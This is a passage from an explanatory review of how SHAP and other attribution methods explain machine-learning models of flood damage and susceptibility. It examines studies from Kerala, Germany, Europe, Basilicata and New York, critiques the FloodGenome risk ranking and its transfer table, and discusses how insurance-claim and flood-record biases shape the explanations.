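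Rainfall data improved predictions substantially, especially a new indicator that compares rain near a building over periods of 1 to 30 days with that location's history since 1950. The same downpour can therefore count as ordinary in the Mediterranean south and extreme in the north. Rainfall data may have helped so much partly because France's most detailed public flood maps covered only 5% of the insured buildings. Details of the building and its surroundings further improved predictions of whether a claim would occur.

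### How badly a flooded house suffers

*2018 Kerala Flood Damage* (2023) draws on interviews with about 270 homeowners in four districts of the Indian state of Kerala after the 2018 floods. The researchers believed they were the first to use SHAP to assess flood damage. They divided each house's repair cost by its replacement cost to get a damage ratio, and sorted the houses into mild (up to 3%), moderate (3% to 15%) and severe damage. The best of the nine algorithms they tried, a random forest, classified 84% of the test houses correctly, but it identified only 8 of the 16 with severe damage.

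SHAP ranked the six features in this order: duration of flooding, floor area, water depth, building age, roof material and wall material. Depth's third place is surprising because engineers' standard damage curves use depth alone. The survey may partly explain this. Half the houses had less than a metre of water, and the researchers measured depth from the ground outside, although houses in Kerala typically stand on plinths 0.2 to 0.8 metres high. A reading of 0.7 metres could therefore mean a wet floor in one house and a dry floor in another, and the model had no feature for plinth height.

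Larger houses had lower damage ratios. The researchers suggest that larger houses in Kerala are better built, which is plausible, but SHAP values cannot show whether this is the reason or whether the ratios are lower because larger houses are worth more. A repair costing 100,000 rupees is 10% of the value of a house worth 1 million rupees but 5% of one worth 2 million.

Floor area was prominent again in a German model. Mohor, Lindenlaub and Thieken (2026), in *Rapid flood damage estimation tool for urban pluvial floods with scarce data*, surveyed households after pluvial floods, in which heavy rain collects on the surface, often far from any river. They used 551 cases to train an XGBoost model of just seven trees to predict the share of a building's value lost. Floor area was more important than water depth by the gain measure. They also replaced each feature in turn with randomly drawn values,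 and the model's accuracy fell most when they replaced flood intensity, which combines the water's depth and speed.

In the German model, larger buildings generally had lower relative losses, as in Kerala. Newer buildings were associated with higher relative losses, whereas in Kerala older houses were more likely to have severe damage.

The SHAP plots also showed that owners' precautions, such as flood barriers, lowered the predicted damage and that heating oil in the water raised it. Mohor and colleagues had fixed both directions before training the model, so the plots confirm only that the software applied those constraints. In a separate check on 44 houses, the model missed all seven with very high damage, so its ranking applies mainly to low and moderate damage.

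### Regional losses across Europe

Floods may also do more harm when they come with other hazards. Ronco, Tilloy and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding hazards increase flood economic losses across Europe*, examined 1,349 floods between 1981 and 2020. They checked whether each one followed or coincided with a drought, heatwave, cold spell, windstorm or earlier period of high river flow. They then trained boosted trees to predict the average loss in each region, on a logarithmic scale. The losses were not limited to homes. To describe the mix of hazards in a region, they used a measure called complexity:

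complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the region's recorded combinations of type i. The score is zero for a region with only one type and 0.69 for a region with two equally common types.

Complexity was among the five most important features and received about 10% of the SHAP credit. Two indices of vulnerability together received 20%. The model was only moderately accurate, with an average correlation of 0.47 between predicted and recorded losses. Complexity also had opposite effects in regions of low and high vulnerability, which its overall rank does not show.

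Ronco and colleagues warn that SHAP values are associations, so they tested the result with a causal forest, a method that estimates one feature's effect after adjusting for others. After adjusting for flood size and vulnerability, they estimated that the effect of complexity on the logarithm of losses was 3.0 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.6). This is better evidence of a cause than a SHAP ranking, but it assumes that they measured every important factor that affects both complexity and losses. They filled gaps in their flood size data with averages, which they say may understate the importance of flood size. This would also weaken any adjustment for flood size.

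### Where the water goes

Flood susceptibility models predict only which land is likely to flood. *Probabilistic flood susceptibility mapping using explainable AI for the Western United States* used SHAP to explain a random forest that reached a ROC-AUC of 0.92. The main factors included low elevation, gentle slopes and rivers whose flow varies widely.

*An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Flood Damage Mapping Using Remote Sensing* (Dal Sasso, Rondinone and colleagues, 2026) set out to map flood damage on the Basilicata coast in southern Italy, but it mostly mapped flooded land. The researchers divided the area into 20-metre cells and trained an XGBoost model on 17 features. They say they marked cells as damaged only if they contained one of 276 official damage records from floods in 2011 and 2013. Yet their dataset has 39,764 "damaged" cells, so the records can account for less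 than 1% of them. The rest probably come from satellite maps of flooded land, which the researchers say elsewhere in the paper that they combined with the records.

Drainage density, the length of channel per square kilometre, received 17.1% of the SHAP credit. Distance to a railway received 16.3%, elevation 15.4%, maximum rainfall 10.7% and distance to a road 7.5%. In partial dependence plots, the predicted chance of damage fell steeply as elevation increased to 25 to 35 metres and as distance from a road increased to 150 to 200 metres, then changed little.

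The railway result depends on the label. With the combined damage and satellite label, predictions were highest near the railway. When Dal Sasso and colleagues trained the same type of model, with the same features, on official flood zones from hydraulic simulations, predictions instead rose with distance from the railway. Distance to the railway also correlated with elevation (about 0.79), so it may partly be a proxy for the low coastal plain.

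In their plots, the model predicted most damage where drainage channels were sparse and almost none above 3.8 kilometres of channel per square kilometre. This doesn't fit their explanation that drainage density ranks first because dense channel networks speed up runoff, or their recommendation to clear channels where the network is dense.

The Basilicata model's measured accuracy also depends on how the test cells are chosen. On randomly chosen cells its ROC-AUC was 0.996, but many of those cells lie next to nearly identical cells in the training data. When Dal Sasso and colleagues held out whole blocks of land for testing, the average fell to 0.674 and the worst block scored 0.33, which is worse than guessing. The thresholds may therefore reflect where floods happened to occur in two particular years. This is especially likely for rainfall, where predictions jumped between 66 and 72 mm.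 Each rainfall value covers about 25 square kilometres, or some 60,000 cells, so the model could use it to identify a particular stretch of coast.

Researchers applied XGBoost and SHAP to New York City weather, terrain, infrastructure and census data over periods of one to seven days. *Impact Analysis of Contributing Factors of NYC Flash Floods* (2025) reports that environmental and geographic factors were strongly related to flood risk, and that median age, house value, population density and race were also important. On the project's website, *Analysis of Contributing Factors of NYC Flash Floods* (Yihan X, Alan Y and colleagues) names maximum temperature and precipitation as key contributors and says that low elevation increases exposure.

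Temperature could be a proxy for the season, since hot weather helps produce the thunderstorms that cause many flash floods. The effects of income and minority status are also hard to separate, because the low-income areas with higher risk were also minority communities. When two features occur together, the importance SHAP assigns to each depends partly on which version of SHAP is used.

### What recurs and what changes

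| Study | What the model predicts | Leading features |
|---|---|---|
| Bowers and colleagues | Claims after a storm, by county or tract | Total rainfall, flow of water vapour |
| Moriah and colleagues | Claims and their cost, by insured home | Rainfall relative to local history |
| *2018 Kerala Flood Damage* | Class of damage ratio, by house | Flood duration, floor area, depth |
| Mohor and colleagues | Share of value lost, by building | Floor space, depth, flood intensity |
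| Ronco and colleagues | Average economic loss, by region | Vulnerability, flood size, exposure, hazard complexity |
| Dal Sasso and colleagues | Mostly flooded land, by 20-metre cell | Drainage density, railway distance, elevation |
| *Probabilistic flood susceptibility mapping using explainable AI for the Western United States* | Land likely to flood | Low elevation, variable river flow, gentle slope |
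| *Impact Analysis of Contributing Factors of NYC Flash Floods* | Flash-flood risk, by neighbourhood | Weather and terrain, then social factors |

Rainfall and low ground recur as important predictors in models that predict when or where flooding happens. The Kerala and German models include neither, because the researchers surveyed households after floods and could ask about the water at each house instead.

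The label can also change the direction of an effect. In California, more homes in a county meant a higher chance of claims, while in Kerala and Germany, a larger home meant a lower damage ratio. These results don't conflict, since a large house can lose a small share of its value and still be expensive to repair.

How much credit social factors receive depends on the study area. Vulnerability features received about 20% of the credit in both California and Europe, but in Basilicata each social feature received less than 4%. Dal Sasso and colleagues note that the towns on that coast have similar populations, so social features could do little to distinguish one place from another.

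The studies also differ in place, features and type of flood, so it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement comes from labels and units. The cleanest test is in Basilicata, where a new label reversed the railway effect but not the elevation effect. Bowers and colleagues found that credit was spread more evenly among the top features in the tract models than in the county models, but the tract models covered only Sacramento County, so the place changed along with the unit. Building age had opposite effects in Kerala and Germany even though both models predicted damage relative to a building's value. Construction methods, the type of flood or the small samples could each be responsible.

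### The case for attribution

A simple linear model gives each feature one slope, so unless an analyst adds interactions in advance, it treats an extra thousand homes as equally important in a mild storm and a severe one. Tree models can learn from the data how one feature's effect depends on another, and explanation methods make these interactions visible. In the California results, for example, the number of homes mattered less as storms grew stronger, and nobody had to specify that interaction beforehand. An emergency manager can use a finding like that to decide which counties to watch in a moderate storm.

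Many of the learned patterns also agree with hydrology. In California, earlier rain and wet soil ranked high among the predictors, which is consistent with saturated ground shedding more water. In Basilicata, low ground raised the predicted risk under all four labels. Deeper water meant more damage in Kerala and Germany. The models learned these relations from the records, except where researchers imposed the direction of a relation.

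This agreement is weaker evidence when researchers interpret the plots only after seeing them than when they write down the direction they expect beforehand. In California, the predicted chance of claims rose with the share of residents living in a floodplain until that share reached 5% to 10%, then fell. Bowers and colleagues suggest that counties with more people at risk prepare better. That may be true, but a steady rise would have seemed just as plausible.

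Explanations are perhaps most useful for finding faults in a model. In the California model, lower household income and a heavier pollution burden went with a lower chance of damage. Bowers and colleagues took this as a sign that insurance claims miss damage among poorer residents, in a state where only about 2% of eligible homeowners have NFIP policies. Accuracy scores could not have revealed the problem, because the test data had the same gap. The researchers also gave each model a feature of random numbers and discarded any real feature that ranked below it. Checks like these work even if the model is wrong about floods, as long as the explanation describes the model correctly.

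## What does the FloodGenome ranking of risk factors show?

FloodGenome ranks ten features of four US metropolitan areas by how much each contributes to a model's estimates of flood risk. Annual average vapour pressure, a measure of moisture in the air, comes first. Liu and Mostafavi take this as a sign that rainfall shapes risk, and they argue that the same features matter in every city. Both conclusions depend on how they built their labels and combined the cities.

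### From claims to risk levels

Liu and Mostafavi set out to measure what they call flood risk disposition, which is how prone an area is to property damage in bad weather, regardless of the particular storm. They compare it to a genetic predisposition to disease. They started with NFIP claims from 2003 to 2023 in the Houston, Miami, New Orleans and New York metropolitan areas, which contain 21,927 census block groups. For each block group, they counted the damaged buildings and calculated the average damage ratio.

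They then sorted each city's block groups into clusters with a method called k-means. The algorithm starts with k centres and assigns each block group to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

Σₖ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μₖ‖²

Here xᵢ holds the two numbers for block group i, μₖ is the centre of cluster k, and the inner sum covers that cluster's members. More clusters give a smaller total, so analysts look for the point where adding another cluster barely reduces it. Liu and Mostafavi chose four clusters per city. They ranked the clusters by multiplying the average number of damaged buildings by the average damage ratio. A cluster averaging 200 damaged buildings and a ratio of 0.1 would score 20 and rank above one averaging 50 buildings and a ratio of 0.3, which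 would score 15.

Block groups without claims formed a separate level 0. Some of the resulting five levels were tiny (one in Houston had only five block groups), so Liu and Mostafavi merged levels until each city had four.

| City | Claims | Claims per block group | Low | Medium | High | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 130,460 | 43 | 282 | 1,720 | 833 | 186 |
| Miami | 19,286 | 5.6 | 1,134 | 199 | 1,915 | 172 |
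| New Orleans | 156,795 | 141 | 616 | 304 | 165 | 25 |
| New York | 172,287 | 12 | 9,301 | 3,944 | 946 | 185 |

The last four columns give the number of block groups at each level. Liu and Mostafavi then trained a random forest to predict the level from the ten features. They gave the rare levels extra weight so that the common ones would not dominate the training. They also tried SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of a rare level by interpolating between similar real ones, but it scored about 0.01 lower in every city.

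FloodGenome trained a model for each city, then one on all four cities together. The combined model's ROC-AUC was 0.89 for the low level, 0.84 for medium, 0.89 for high and 0.96 for extreme.

### The ranking and the claim of universality

In the combined model, SHAP ranked vapour pressure first, followed by HAND, elevation, impervious surfaces, building area, distance to the coast, foundation height, distance to a stream, building age and surface roughness. Liu and Mostafavi explain vapour pressure's rank by its link to rain, since moister air tends to bring more frequent and heavier downpours. They say that HAND shows where stormwater collects, that impervious surfaces such as roads and roofs stop water soaking into the ground, and that building area measures how much property is exposed.

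Liu and Mostafavi also compared the top five features in the single-city models. Building area was among them in all four cities. HAND and impervious surfaces were in the top five in Houston, Miami and New York, and elevation was in the top five in Miami, New Orleans and New York. They conclude that the drivers of flood risk are universal, based on this overlap and on a test that applied models from one city to another. They encourage officials to adopt strategies that have worked elsewhere, and suggest zoning rules that limit building on land with low HAND.

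Other research supports parts of the ranking. Dey and Shao (2026) studied flood damage along the US Gulf and Atlantic coasts using 16 factors and three types of model, and found that risk was greatest in low-lying, densely developed areas with many drainage channels. According to the study's data page, *A tale of two coasts*, low elevation was the most influential factor. These findings fit FloodGenome's high rankings for HAND, elevation, impervious surfaces and building area better than its top ranking for vapour pressure.

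The overlap between the four cities is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and Mostafavi name four features that rank in the top five in at least three cities. If the rankings were random, each of the ten features would have an even chance of reaching a city's top five, and on average about three would do so in at least three cities.

New Orleans is an exception, because HAND and impervious surfaces were not among the shared top-five features there. Much of the city lies below sea level, behind levees, and relies on pumps for drainage, so height above the nearest stream may be a poor predictor of where water collects. A zoning rule based on HAND might make sense in Houston but do little in New Orleans.

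### What "low" and "high" mean in each city

In Houston, Miami and New York, block groups labeled "low" had no claims. In New Orleans only 14 block groups had none, and Liu and Mostafavi merged them with the 602 in the next level up, so almost every "low" block group there had claims. In Houston, the lowest-ranked cluster with claims is labeled "medium" instead. Without the merger, "low" would cover about 1% of block groups in New Orleans rather than 55%.

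The other levels aren't comparable between cities either, because k-means ran separately in each city. More than half of Miami's block groups are "high". Even if every claim in the Miami area came from those 1,915 block groups, they would average 10 claims each over 21 years. The average for all block groups in New Orleans, including the "low" ones, is 141. Differences in who buys flood insurance may explain part of that gap.

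The number of damaged buildings may also have influenced the levels far more than the damage ratio did. Liu and Mostafavi don't mention putting the two on a common scale before clustering. On their original scales, a difference of ten buildings adds 100 to the squared distance between two block groups, while the difference between damage ratios of 0.1 and 0.9 adds only 0.64.

If counts did dominate, the label would tend to be higher in places with many insured buildings. That could partly explain why building area is among the top five features in every city, if it measures the total area for the block group. A block group with 900 houses has more opportunities for a claim than one with 300, even if each house is equally safe. This can reasonably be called exposure, but having more neighbours doesn't put a house at greater risk.

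### Vapour pressure as a proxy for the city

Two block groups with identical buildings, terrain and claims could have different labels because they are in different cities. The combined model can therefore improve its predictions by using features that indicate a block group's city, and vapour pressure could be one of them.

The vapour-pressure feature in FloodGenome is largely a transformed map of temperature. Its data come from Daymet, a set of weather maps with a resolution of one kilometre. *Daymet* (Thornton, Thornton and colleagues, 2016), the version that FloodGenome cites, calculates vapour pressure from estimates of the day's minimum temperature and its average daylight temperature. *Gridded daily weather data for North America with comprehensive uncertainty quantification* (Thornton, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) explains that, for the next version, weather stations supply temperature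 and precipitation readings. Humidity readings are not among the inputs. In that later version, precipitation also plays some part in the vapour-pressure estimates, according to ORNL DAAC's *Daymet* guide.

Temperature clearly separates some of these cities. Air saturated at 21°C, roughly the average nightly low in Miami, has a vapour pressure of about 2,500 pascals. At 9°C, roughly the average low in New York, it is about 1,150 pascals. A one-degree difference within a metropolitan area changes vapour pressure by only 6% or 7%. A single split on vapour pressure could therefore separate New York, which has about two thirds of all the block groups, from the three southern cities. In New York 65% of block groups are "low", compared with 27% in the other three cities combined.

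The published counts are enough to calculate how well the city alone predicts a block group's risk level, a comparison that Liu and Mostafavi did not make. Guessing "low" for every block group would be right 51.7% of the time. Guessing each city's most common level ("medium" in Houston, "high" in Miami and "low" in the other two) would be right 61.8% of the time.

A similar calculation gives ROC-AUC scores that can be compared with the model's. The guess for each block group is the share of its city's block groups at the level in question.

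| Risk level | ROC-AUC from the city alone | ROC-AUC of the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Medium | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| High | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Extreme | 0.68 | 0.96 |

The forest clearly learned more than which city a block group is in, especially for the extreme level. But knowing the city helps a lot in predicting the "high" level, because half of all "high" block groups are in Miami. The test scores could not reveal this shortcut, since all four cities appear in both the training and the test data.

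A feature can also have a large SHAP value just because it identifies the city. A model given only the city would predict the share of "low" block groups there, which is 0.65 in New York and 0.09 in Houston, against a baseline of 0.52 for all block groups. The city feature's average absolute SHAP value would be 0.17. If each block group were compared only with others in the same city, the value would be zero.

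A feature that stands in for the city should matter less in models trained on one city. Vapour pressure ranks first when Liu and Mostafavi combine the cities, but they don't mention it when they discuss the features that recur in the single-city top fives. This is consistent with its main use being to tell cities apart, but doesn't prove it, because vapour pressure could still rank highly in one or two of the cities.

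Liu and Mostafavi published the study in *Environmental Research: Infrastructure and Sustainability* in 2025. The published abstract highlights elevation and impervious surfaces but omits vapour pressure, which the 2024 preprint's abstract listed first. Abstracts include only some results, so the omission doesn't show that the ranking changed.

Heavy rain from warm, moist Gulf air may partly explain why Houston and Miami have a smaller share of claim-free block groups than New York. But four cities provide only four broad climates to compare, and the cities also differ in drainage, insurance coverage and recent hurricanes. The model cannot separate those differences from the effect of climate. In New Orleans, "low" covers 55% of block groups because of the merger, not the climate.

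The most direct test would be to retrain the model with the city's name in place of vapour pressure. If the model did about as well, vapour pressure would have added little beyond the city's identity. If it did clearly worse, vapour pressure would also carry information about differences within cities, though that information could reflect nearness to the sea, which keeps nights mild, rather than rainfall. Another option is to replace vapour pressure with annual precipitation, which Daymet also supplies, but the result would be harder to interpret because annual rainfall also differs between cities and could equally serve as a proxy for the city.

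It would also help to recalculate the SHAP values with a separate baseline for each city, much as Zhao and colleagues did for communities in Beijing. Any importance that vapour pressure still had would then reflect differences between neighbourhoods within Miami, for example, rather than differences between Miami and New York.

### The transfer table

The main evidence for universal drivers is a transfer test. Liu and Mostafavi say that they trained a model on each city and then used it to predict risk levels in the others. These are the ROC-AUC scores, with rows and columns as they describe them:

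| Training city | Tested in New Orleans | Tested in New York | Tested in Houston | Tested in Miami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| New York | 0.880 | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Houston | 0.779 | 0.785 | 0.787 | 0.786 |
| Miami | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.773 | 0.775 |

Liu and Mostafavi note that most of the transferred models perform well compared with the originals. The model trained in New Orleans scores 0.929 in Houston, where Houston's own model scores 0.787. The Houston model scores 0.779 in New Orleans. Scores depend much more on the training city, which changes them by up to 0.156, than on the test city, which changes them by at most 0.008.

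This pattern is strange because scores should normally vary with the test city, since some cities should be harder to predict than others whichever model is used. The rows and columns may have been swapped. If so, block groups in New Orleans would be easy for every model to classify and those in Miami hard, which is more plausible.

A testing error could also produce such a table. If the code tested each model on data from its own training city, every row would be nearly constant. Or perhaps only the model's settings, such as the number and depth of trees, were transferred, and the forest was retrained in each city. If the rows and columns were also swapped, that would explain why the choice of source city hardly matters. The scores may also be correct as printed, but then a model trained on 1,110 block groups in New Orleans would predict flood risk in Houston better than one trained on Houston's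 own 3,021.

The published scores can't settle which explanation is right. Rerunning the code could, and Liu and Mostafavi offer it on request.

If the rows and columns were swapped, the New York model scored 0.776 in Miami, compared with 0.775 for Miami's own model. But New York's training data almost certainly contain no vapour pressures as high as Miami's. The New York forest would therefore send every Miami block group down the same branch at each split on vapour pressure, and could not use that feature to tell them apart. If the transfer really worked that well, vapour pressure must add very little to predictions within Miami. That would support universality for some of the other features but not for vapour pressure, which ranks first.

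The test also does not show whether the risk levels depend on particular storms, because FloodGenome pools 21 years of claims and its test data include the same storms as its training data. Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, Sandy hit New York in 2012 and Harvey hit Houston in 2017, and their paths helped determine which block groups had claims. Training a model on one flood and testing it on another is one way to check for this dependence. Texas Tech University's *CECREH Study Examines Flood-Loss Model Transferability* describes a comparison across events, covering insured housing losses from the 2016 Tax Day Flood, Harvey and Hurricane Irma.

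### Paving 20% more land

Liu and Mostafavi also used FloodGenome to estimate how future development could change flood risk. They increased impervious surface by 20%, ran the model again, and mapped the block groups whose predicted risk rose by one or two levels. They did the same for building area. They suggest that planners could use the maps to decide where to control development strictly.

The maps show how the model's output responds to an edited input, which may differ from the actual effect of paving. Heavily paved block groups tend to differ from others in the age and density of their buildings, and probably in their drains and insurance coverage. The forest can adjust only for differences that its ten features capture.

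The imperviousness data describe 2019, but the claims go back to 2003. In New Orleans, the model therefore relates damage from Katrina to the city as it stood 14 years later. Where people rebuilt on higher foundations after a flood, the model could associate raised houses with more damage.

The edited block groups may also be unrealistic, because new development usually changes several features together. For example, FloodGenome estimates surface roughness from land cover, so replacing grass with asphalt should change roughness as well as imperviousness. If an experiment changes only imperviousness, the edited block group has pavement that slows water as much as grass does.

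The size of the increase is also unclear. If 20% means a relative increase, a block group that is 30% impervious rises to 36%, but one that is 90% impervious would reach an impossible 108%. A random forest would process that value without an error, handling it like the highest values in its training data.

Water also crosses the boundaries between block groups, but FloodGenome predicts each block group's risk only from that block group's own features. Paving a hillside can flood the neighbourhood below, yet the model could raise the predicted risk only for the hillside. A planner who used the map to restrict building only in the highlighted areas might miss the development that does the most harm.

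Changes in level are also a crude measure. Suppose the forest gives a block group a 45% probability of "medium" and 44% of "high". A tiny edit to its inputs could move it up a level, while a much larger increase in another block group's risk might not cross a boundary. The maps also have no colour for block groups whose predicted level falls, although a standard random forest can lower its prediction when paving increases. Publishing the change in each level's probability would show the size of each shift and any decreases in predicted risk.

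Researchers could test the scenario on historical data. They would find block groups where impervious surface grew substantially between two dates, predict how their risk would change, and compare the prediction with later claims, allowing for differences in rainfall and insurance. A hydraulic simulation of one watershed before and after paving would be a second check, and would include downstream effects.

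### From block groups to 500-metre squares

Liu and Mostafavi also used the model to map Harris County, which includes Houston, in 500-metre squares. They recalculated the features for each square and applied the model they had trained on block groups. They present the map as a supplement to existing floodplain maps, but they report no test of its accuracy at that scale.

A relation between averages may not hold for smaller areas. Suppose half the houses in a block group stand 1 metre above the nearest stream and half stand 9 metres above. Floods damage 40% of the lower houses and none of the higher ones. The block group then has an average HAND of 5 metres and damage to 20% of its houses. A model trained on many such block groups would learn that a HAND of 5 metres goes with 20% damage, and would predict 20% damage for a small square where every house stands 5 metres above the stream, even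 if water never gets that high.

The risk levels also don't transfer directly from block groups to 500-metre squares. They depend partly on the number of damaged buildings in a block group, and block groups vary greatly in area. A 500-metre square on the edge of Houston might contain only a handful of houses, so "high" can't mean the same number of damaged buildings there as in a suburban block group with several hundred homes.

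The map is also less detailed than its grid. One Daymet cell covers about four of the squares, so neighbouring squares often have the same value for the model's top-ranked feature. HAND and elevation come from finer data and may separate a creek bank from the higher ground behind it. The ranking of features could also change at this scale. In EGU's *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods* (2026), a flood researcher says the "most important" features could change with the spatial scale, the choice of predictors or the method of interpretation.

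Local accuracy matters for uses such as the one described in KXXV's television report *Can AI help prevent flooding*, which presented FloodGenome as a way for disaster agencies to send resources to the most affected neighbourhoods before a flood. The report said the program drew on 50 years of flood data from across the country, but the published study used 21 years of claims from four metropolitan areas.

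Checking the map would require damage records with precise locations, but public NFIP records give only approximate locations. Kawakami and colleagues corrected their claims and policy data for this location uncertainty, and they predicted damage for cells just over a kilometre wide. For Harris County, inspectors' records of damaged addresses after a major flood would allow a more direct test. Researchers could count the damaged and undamaged buildings in each square and see whether the fine map predicts those counts better than giving every square the risk level of its block group.

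## How do insurance claims and flood records shape the explanation?

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still mislead people about floods, because the model learned from incomplete or inaccurate records. Insurance claims leave out uninsured houses, give only rough locations and sometimes have the wrong date. With flood maps, researchers have to decide which places count as "not flooded". Any of these problems can change which feature the explanation ranks as most important.

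### Who appears in the claims

Only an insured property can produce an NFIP claim, and Kawakami and colleagues cite an estimate that about two thirds of flood losses are uninsured. This gap matters more because insured houses aren't a random sample of all houses. US law requires many mortgage borrowers in FEMA's high-risk zones to have flood insurance, and many other households buy it only after a severe flood.

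Suppose a storm damages 100 of the 1,000 houses in each of two districts. District A also flooded five years ago, and 30% of its households now have insurance, compared with 10% in district B. If the storm damages insured and uninsured houses at the same rate, A produces 30 claims and B produces 10. A model trained on claims per house would predict 3% for A and 1% for B.

With both districts as the comparison group, the baseline is 2%. If the model tells the districts apart by whether they flooded before, that feature gets a SHAP value of +1 percentage point in A and −1 in B, giving predictions of 3% and 1%. A reader could conclude that past flooding triples the risk, even though the storm did equal damage in both districts. If the model uses household income instead, and A is richer, the same values would suggest that richer districts flood more.

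Dividing claims by policies solves the problem here, because 10% of policyholders claim in each district. But the claim rate can also mislead if B's few policyholders mostly live beside a creek. Then 25 of its 100 policies might lead to claims, and B would look two and a half times as risky as A.

Kawakami and colleagues included the number of active policies among their model's inputs, so it can learn that places with few policies produce few claims. The policy counts also change the meaning of the model's "exposure" group, which combines them with an inventory of buildings. Removing that group reduced accuracy more than removing any other except weather. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that exposure shows which buildings are in the path of damaging rain. Some of its importance could come from showing where people have insurance, which does not indicate whether a particular house will flood.

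Insurance take-up can also hide the benefit of flood protection. The Community Rating System gives insurance discounts in places that reduce their flood risk. These discounts also encourage people to buy insurance, which tends to increase claims, so a model trained on claims could understate how much damage the programme prevents. The Florida study *From Explaining to Enabling* trains only on claims with a positive loss, which avoids having to model who claims but still leaves out every uninsured house.

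### Rough locations

To protect privacy, the public NFIP records leave out addresses. They give the census tract, the ZIP code, and the latitude and longitude rounded to the nearest tenth of a degree. Kawakami and colleagues narrowed each claim's location to the area that matched all three. The median area was 1.7 square kilometres, but a few very large rural areas raised the average to 7.7.

They then marked every grid square that touched this area as having a claim, and gave less weight to claims with larger areas. Each square covers about 1.4 square kilometres, so a claim located only to within 7.7 square kilometres gets a weight of about 0.18.

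These errors probably affect terrain features more than rainfall. HAND can rise by several metres between a creek bank and the next street, so a claim from a low-lying house may be matched to higher ground, whereas rainfall is more often similar a kilometre away. The blurred locations therefore weaken the link between terrain and claims, and could make terrain look less important than it is. A researcher with exact addresses could measure the effect by training one model on the true locations and another on blurred ones, then comparing the feature importance rankings.

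### Moving claims to rainier days

The dates are unreliable too, because owners may report late, make mistakes or give the wrong cause of damage. Kawakami and colleagues used only claims filed under "accumulation of rainfall or snowmelt" and checked each date against rainfall records:

1. If the wettest hour of the reported day brought more than 10 mm at the claim's location, they kept the date.
2. Otherwise, they looked at the three days before and after, and found the day with the wettest hour. If that hour exceeded 10 mm, they moved the claim to that day.
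3. If no day in the window passed, they discarded the claim.

The reported date was kept for 81.1% of claims and changed for 12.9%, and the remaining 6.0% of claims were discarded. For example, if a claim was dated Thursday, when the wettest hour brought 2 mm of rain, but Tuesday had an hour with 18 mm, the claim would be moved to Tuesday.

This rule builds some of rainfall's importance into the label. Kawakami and colleagues don't measure how much, so the following is inferred from their procedure. Before the correction, 18.9% of claims fell on days without an hour of at least 10 mm of rain, and afterwards none did. The model can therefore learn that claims never happen on such days, which is true in the data only because of the rule.

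Some of the moved claims may also have landed on a wet day by chance. About 68% of the claims that failed the first check passed the second. If one day in ten has an hour with more than 10 mm of rain, and wet days occur independently, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the six other days in a claim's window is wet, even if the claim has no connection to rain.

However, the rule did not create the link between rain and claims. More than four fifths of claims satisfied it on their original dates, although few days in most places have such heavy rain. Kawakami and colleagues also included a claim-free day only if its wettest hour, averaged across the whole 75-kilometre area, exceeded the same 10 mm threshold. Telling stormy days from dry ones therefore adds little to the model's measured performance. But the data also include squares without claims on days when another square in the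 same area had one. If the storm missed some of those squares, the model can identify them as claim-free from their low rainfall alone.

The correction may have a larger effect on which kind of weather looks important. Twenty hours of steady rain at 5 mm an hour would bring 100 mm and still fail the check. Snowmelt on a dry day would also fail, even though the claim category includes it. The check therefore favours short, intense rain over long rain and snowmelt.

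When Kawakami and colleagues removed the weather inputs, the model's accuracy fell sharply. But they trained and tested that version on the corrected dates, so the result can't separate the effect of rain from the effect of the correction. Researchers could check this by correcting the dates without using rainfall, for example by moving an isolated claim to the date on most nearby claims, and seeing how much of rainfall's importance remains.

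### Choosing the places that did not flood

A model of where floods happen needs examples of places that stayed dry, but few records list them, so researchers usually choose these points themselves. *Flood Susceptibility Assessment with Random Sampling Strategy in Ensemble Learning*, a study of Kunming, China, drew them at random from areas with no recorded flood. Razavi-Termeh, Sadeghi-Niaraki and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting-Edge strategies for absence data identification in natural hazards*, warn that purely random points may be a poor choice and that a model's performance depends heavily on the sampling.

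The sampling can also reverse a ranking of features. Suppose a region has 200 sites on low ground and 800 on high ground, and half the sites at each level have poor drains. A storm floods only the 100 low sites with poor drains. A researcher trains a model on those 100 sites and 100 dry ones. The table shows each feature's average absolute SHAP value, with the 200 training sites as the comparison group.

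| Source of the 100 dry sites | Ground height | Drains |
|---|---|---|
| High ground only | 0.50 | 0 |
| Random choice from all dry sites | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Low ground only | 0 | 0.50 |

In the first row, a decision tree can classify every training site correctly using only whether the site is on low ground. In the middle row, it needs both ground level and drains. In the last row, all the sites are low, so it uses only drains. All three models would score perfectly on test sites chosen in the same way, so accuracy would not reveal the difference. But across the whole region, the first model would wrongly flag the 100 low sites with good drains, and the third would wrongly flag the 400 high sites with poor ones.

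Real sampling rules can have similar effects. In *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) mapped flash floods in the Indian Himalayan state of Himachal Pradesh and kept every dry point at least one kilometre from any recorded flood. This helps avoid labelling part of a flooded area as dry. In a narrow valley, however, a point one kilometre from the flooded riverbank may be far up a hillside, which would make elevation and slope better at separating flooded points from dry ones.

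In *Enhancing flood susceptibility predictions by using certainty factor in non-flood selection*, Yang, Chen and colleagues chose dry points in Guangdong, China, using a "certainty factor", which usually rates places by how often floods have occurred on similar land. If the features used for that rating are also inputs to the model, their apparent importance will partly reflect how the dry points were chosen.

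Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Ensemble Machine Learning Framework for Flood Susceptibility Mapping*, compared three ways of choosing dry points in Guangzhou. The first was random, and the second drew from five types of terrain and land cover in proportion to their area. The third, their own method, preferred places with a high score on this formula:

suitability = 0.6 × d / (d + α) + 0.4 × (1 − √K)

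Here d is the distance to the nearest recorded flood, α is the typical distance between neighbouring recorded floods, and K is the local density of recorded floods on a scale from 0 to 1. A place where d equals α and K is 0.25 scores 0.50. A place nine times as far from the nearest recorded flood, with no recorded floods around it, scores 0.94.

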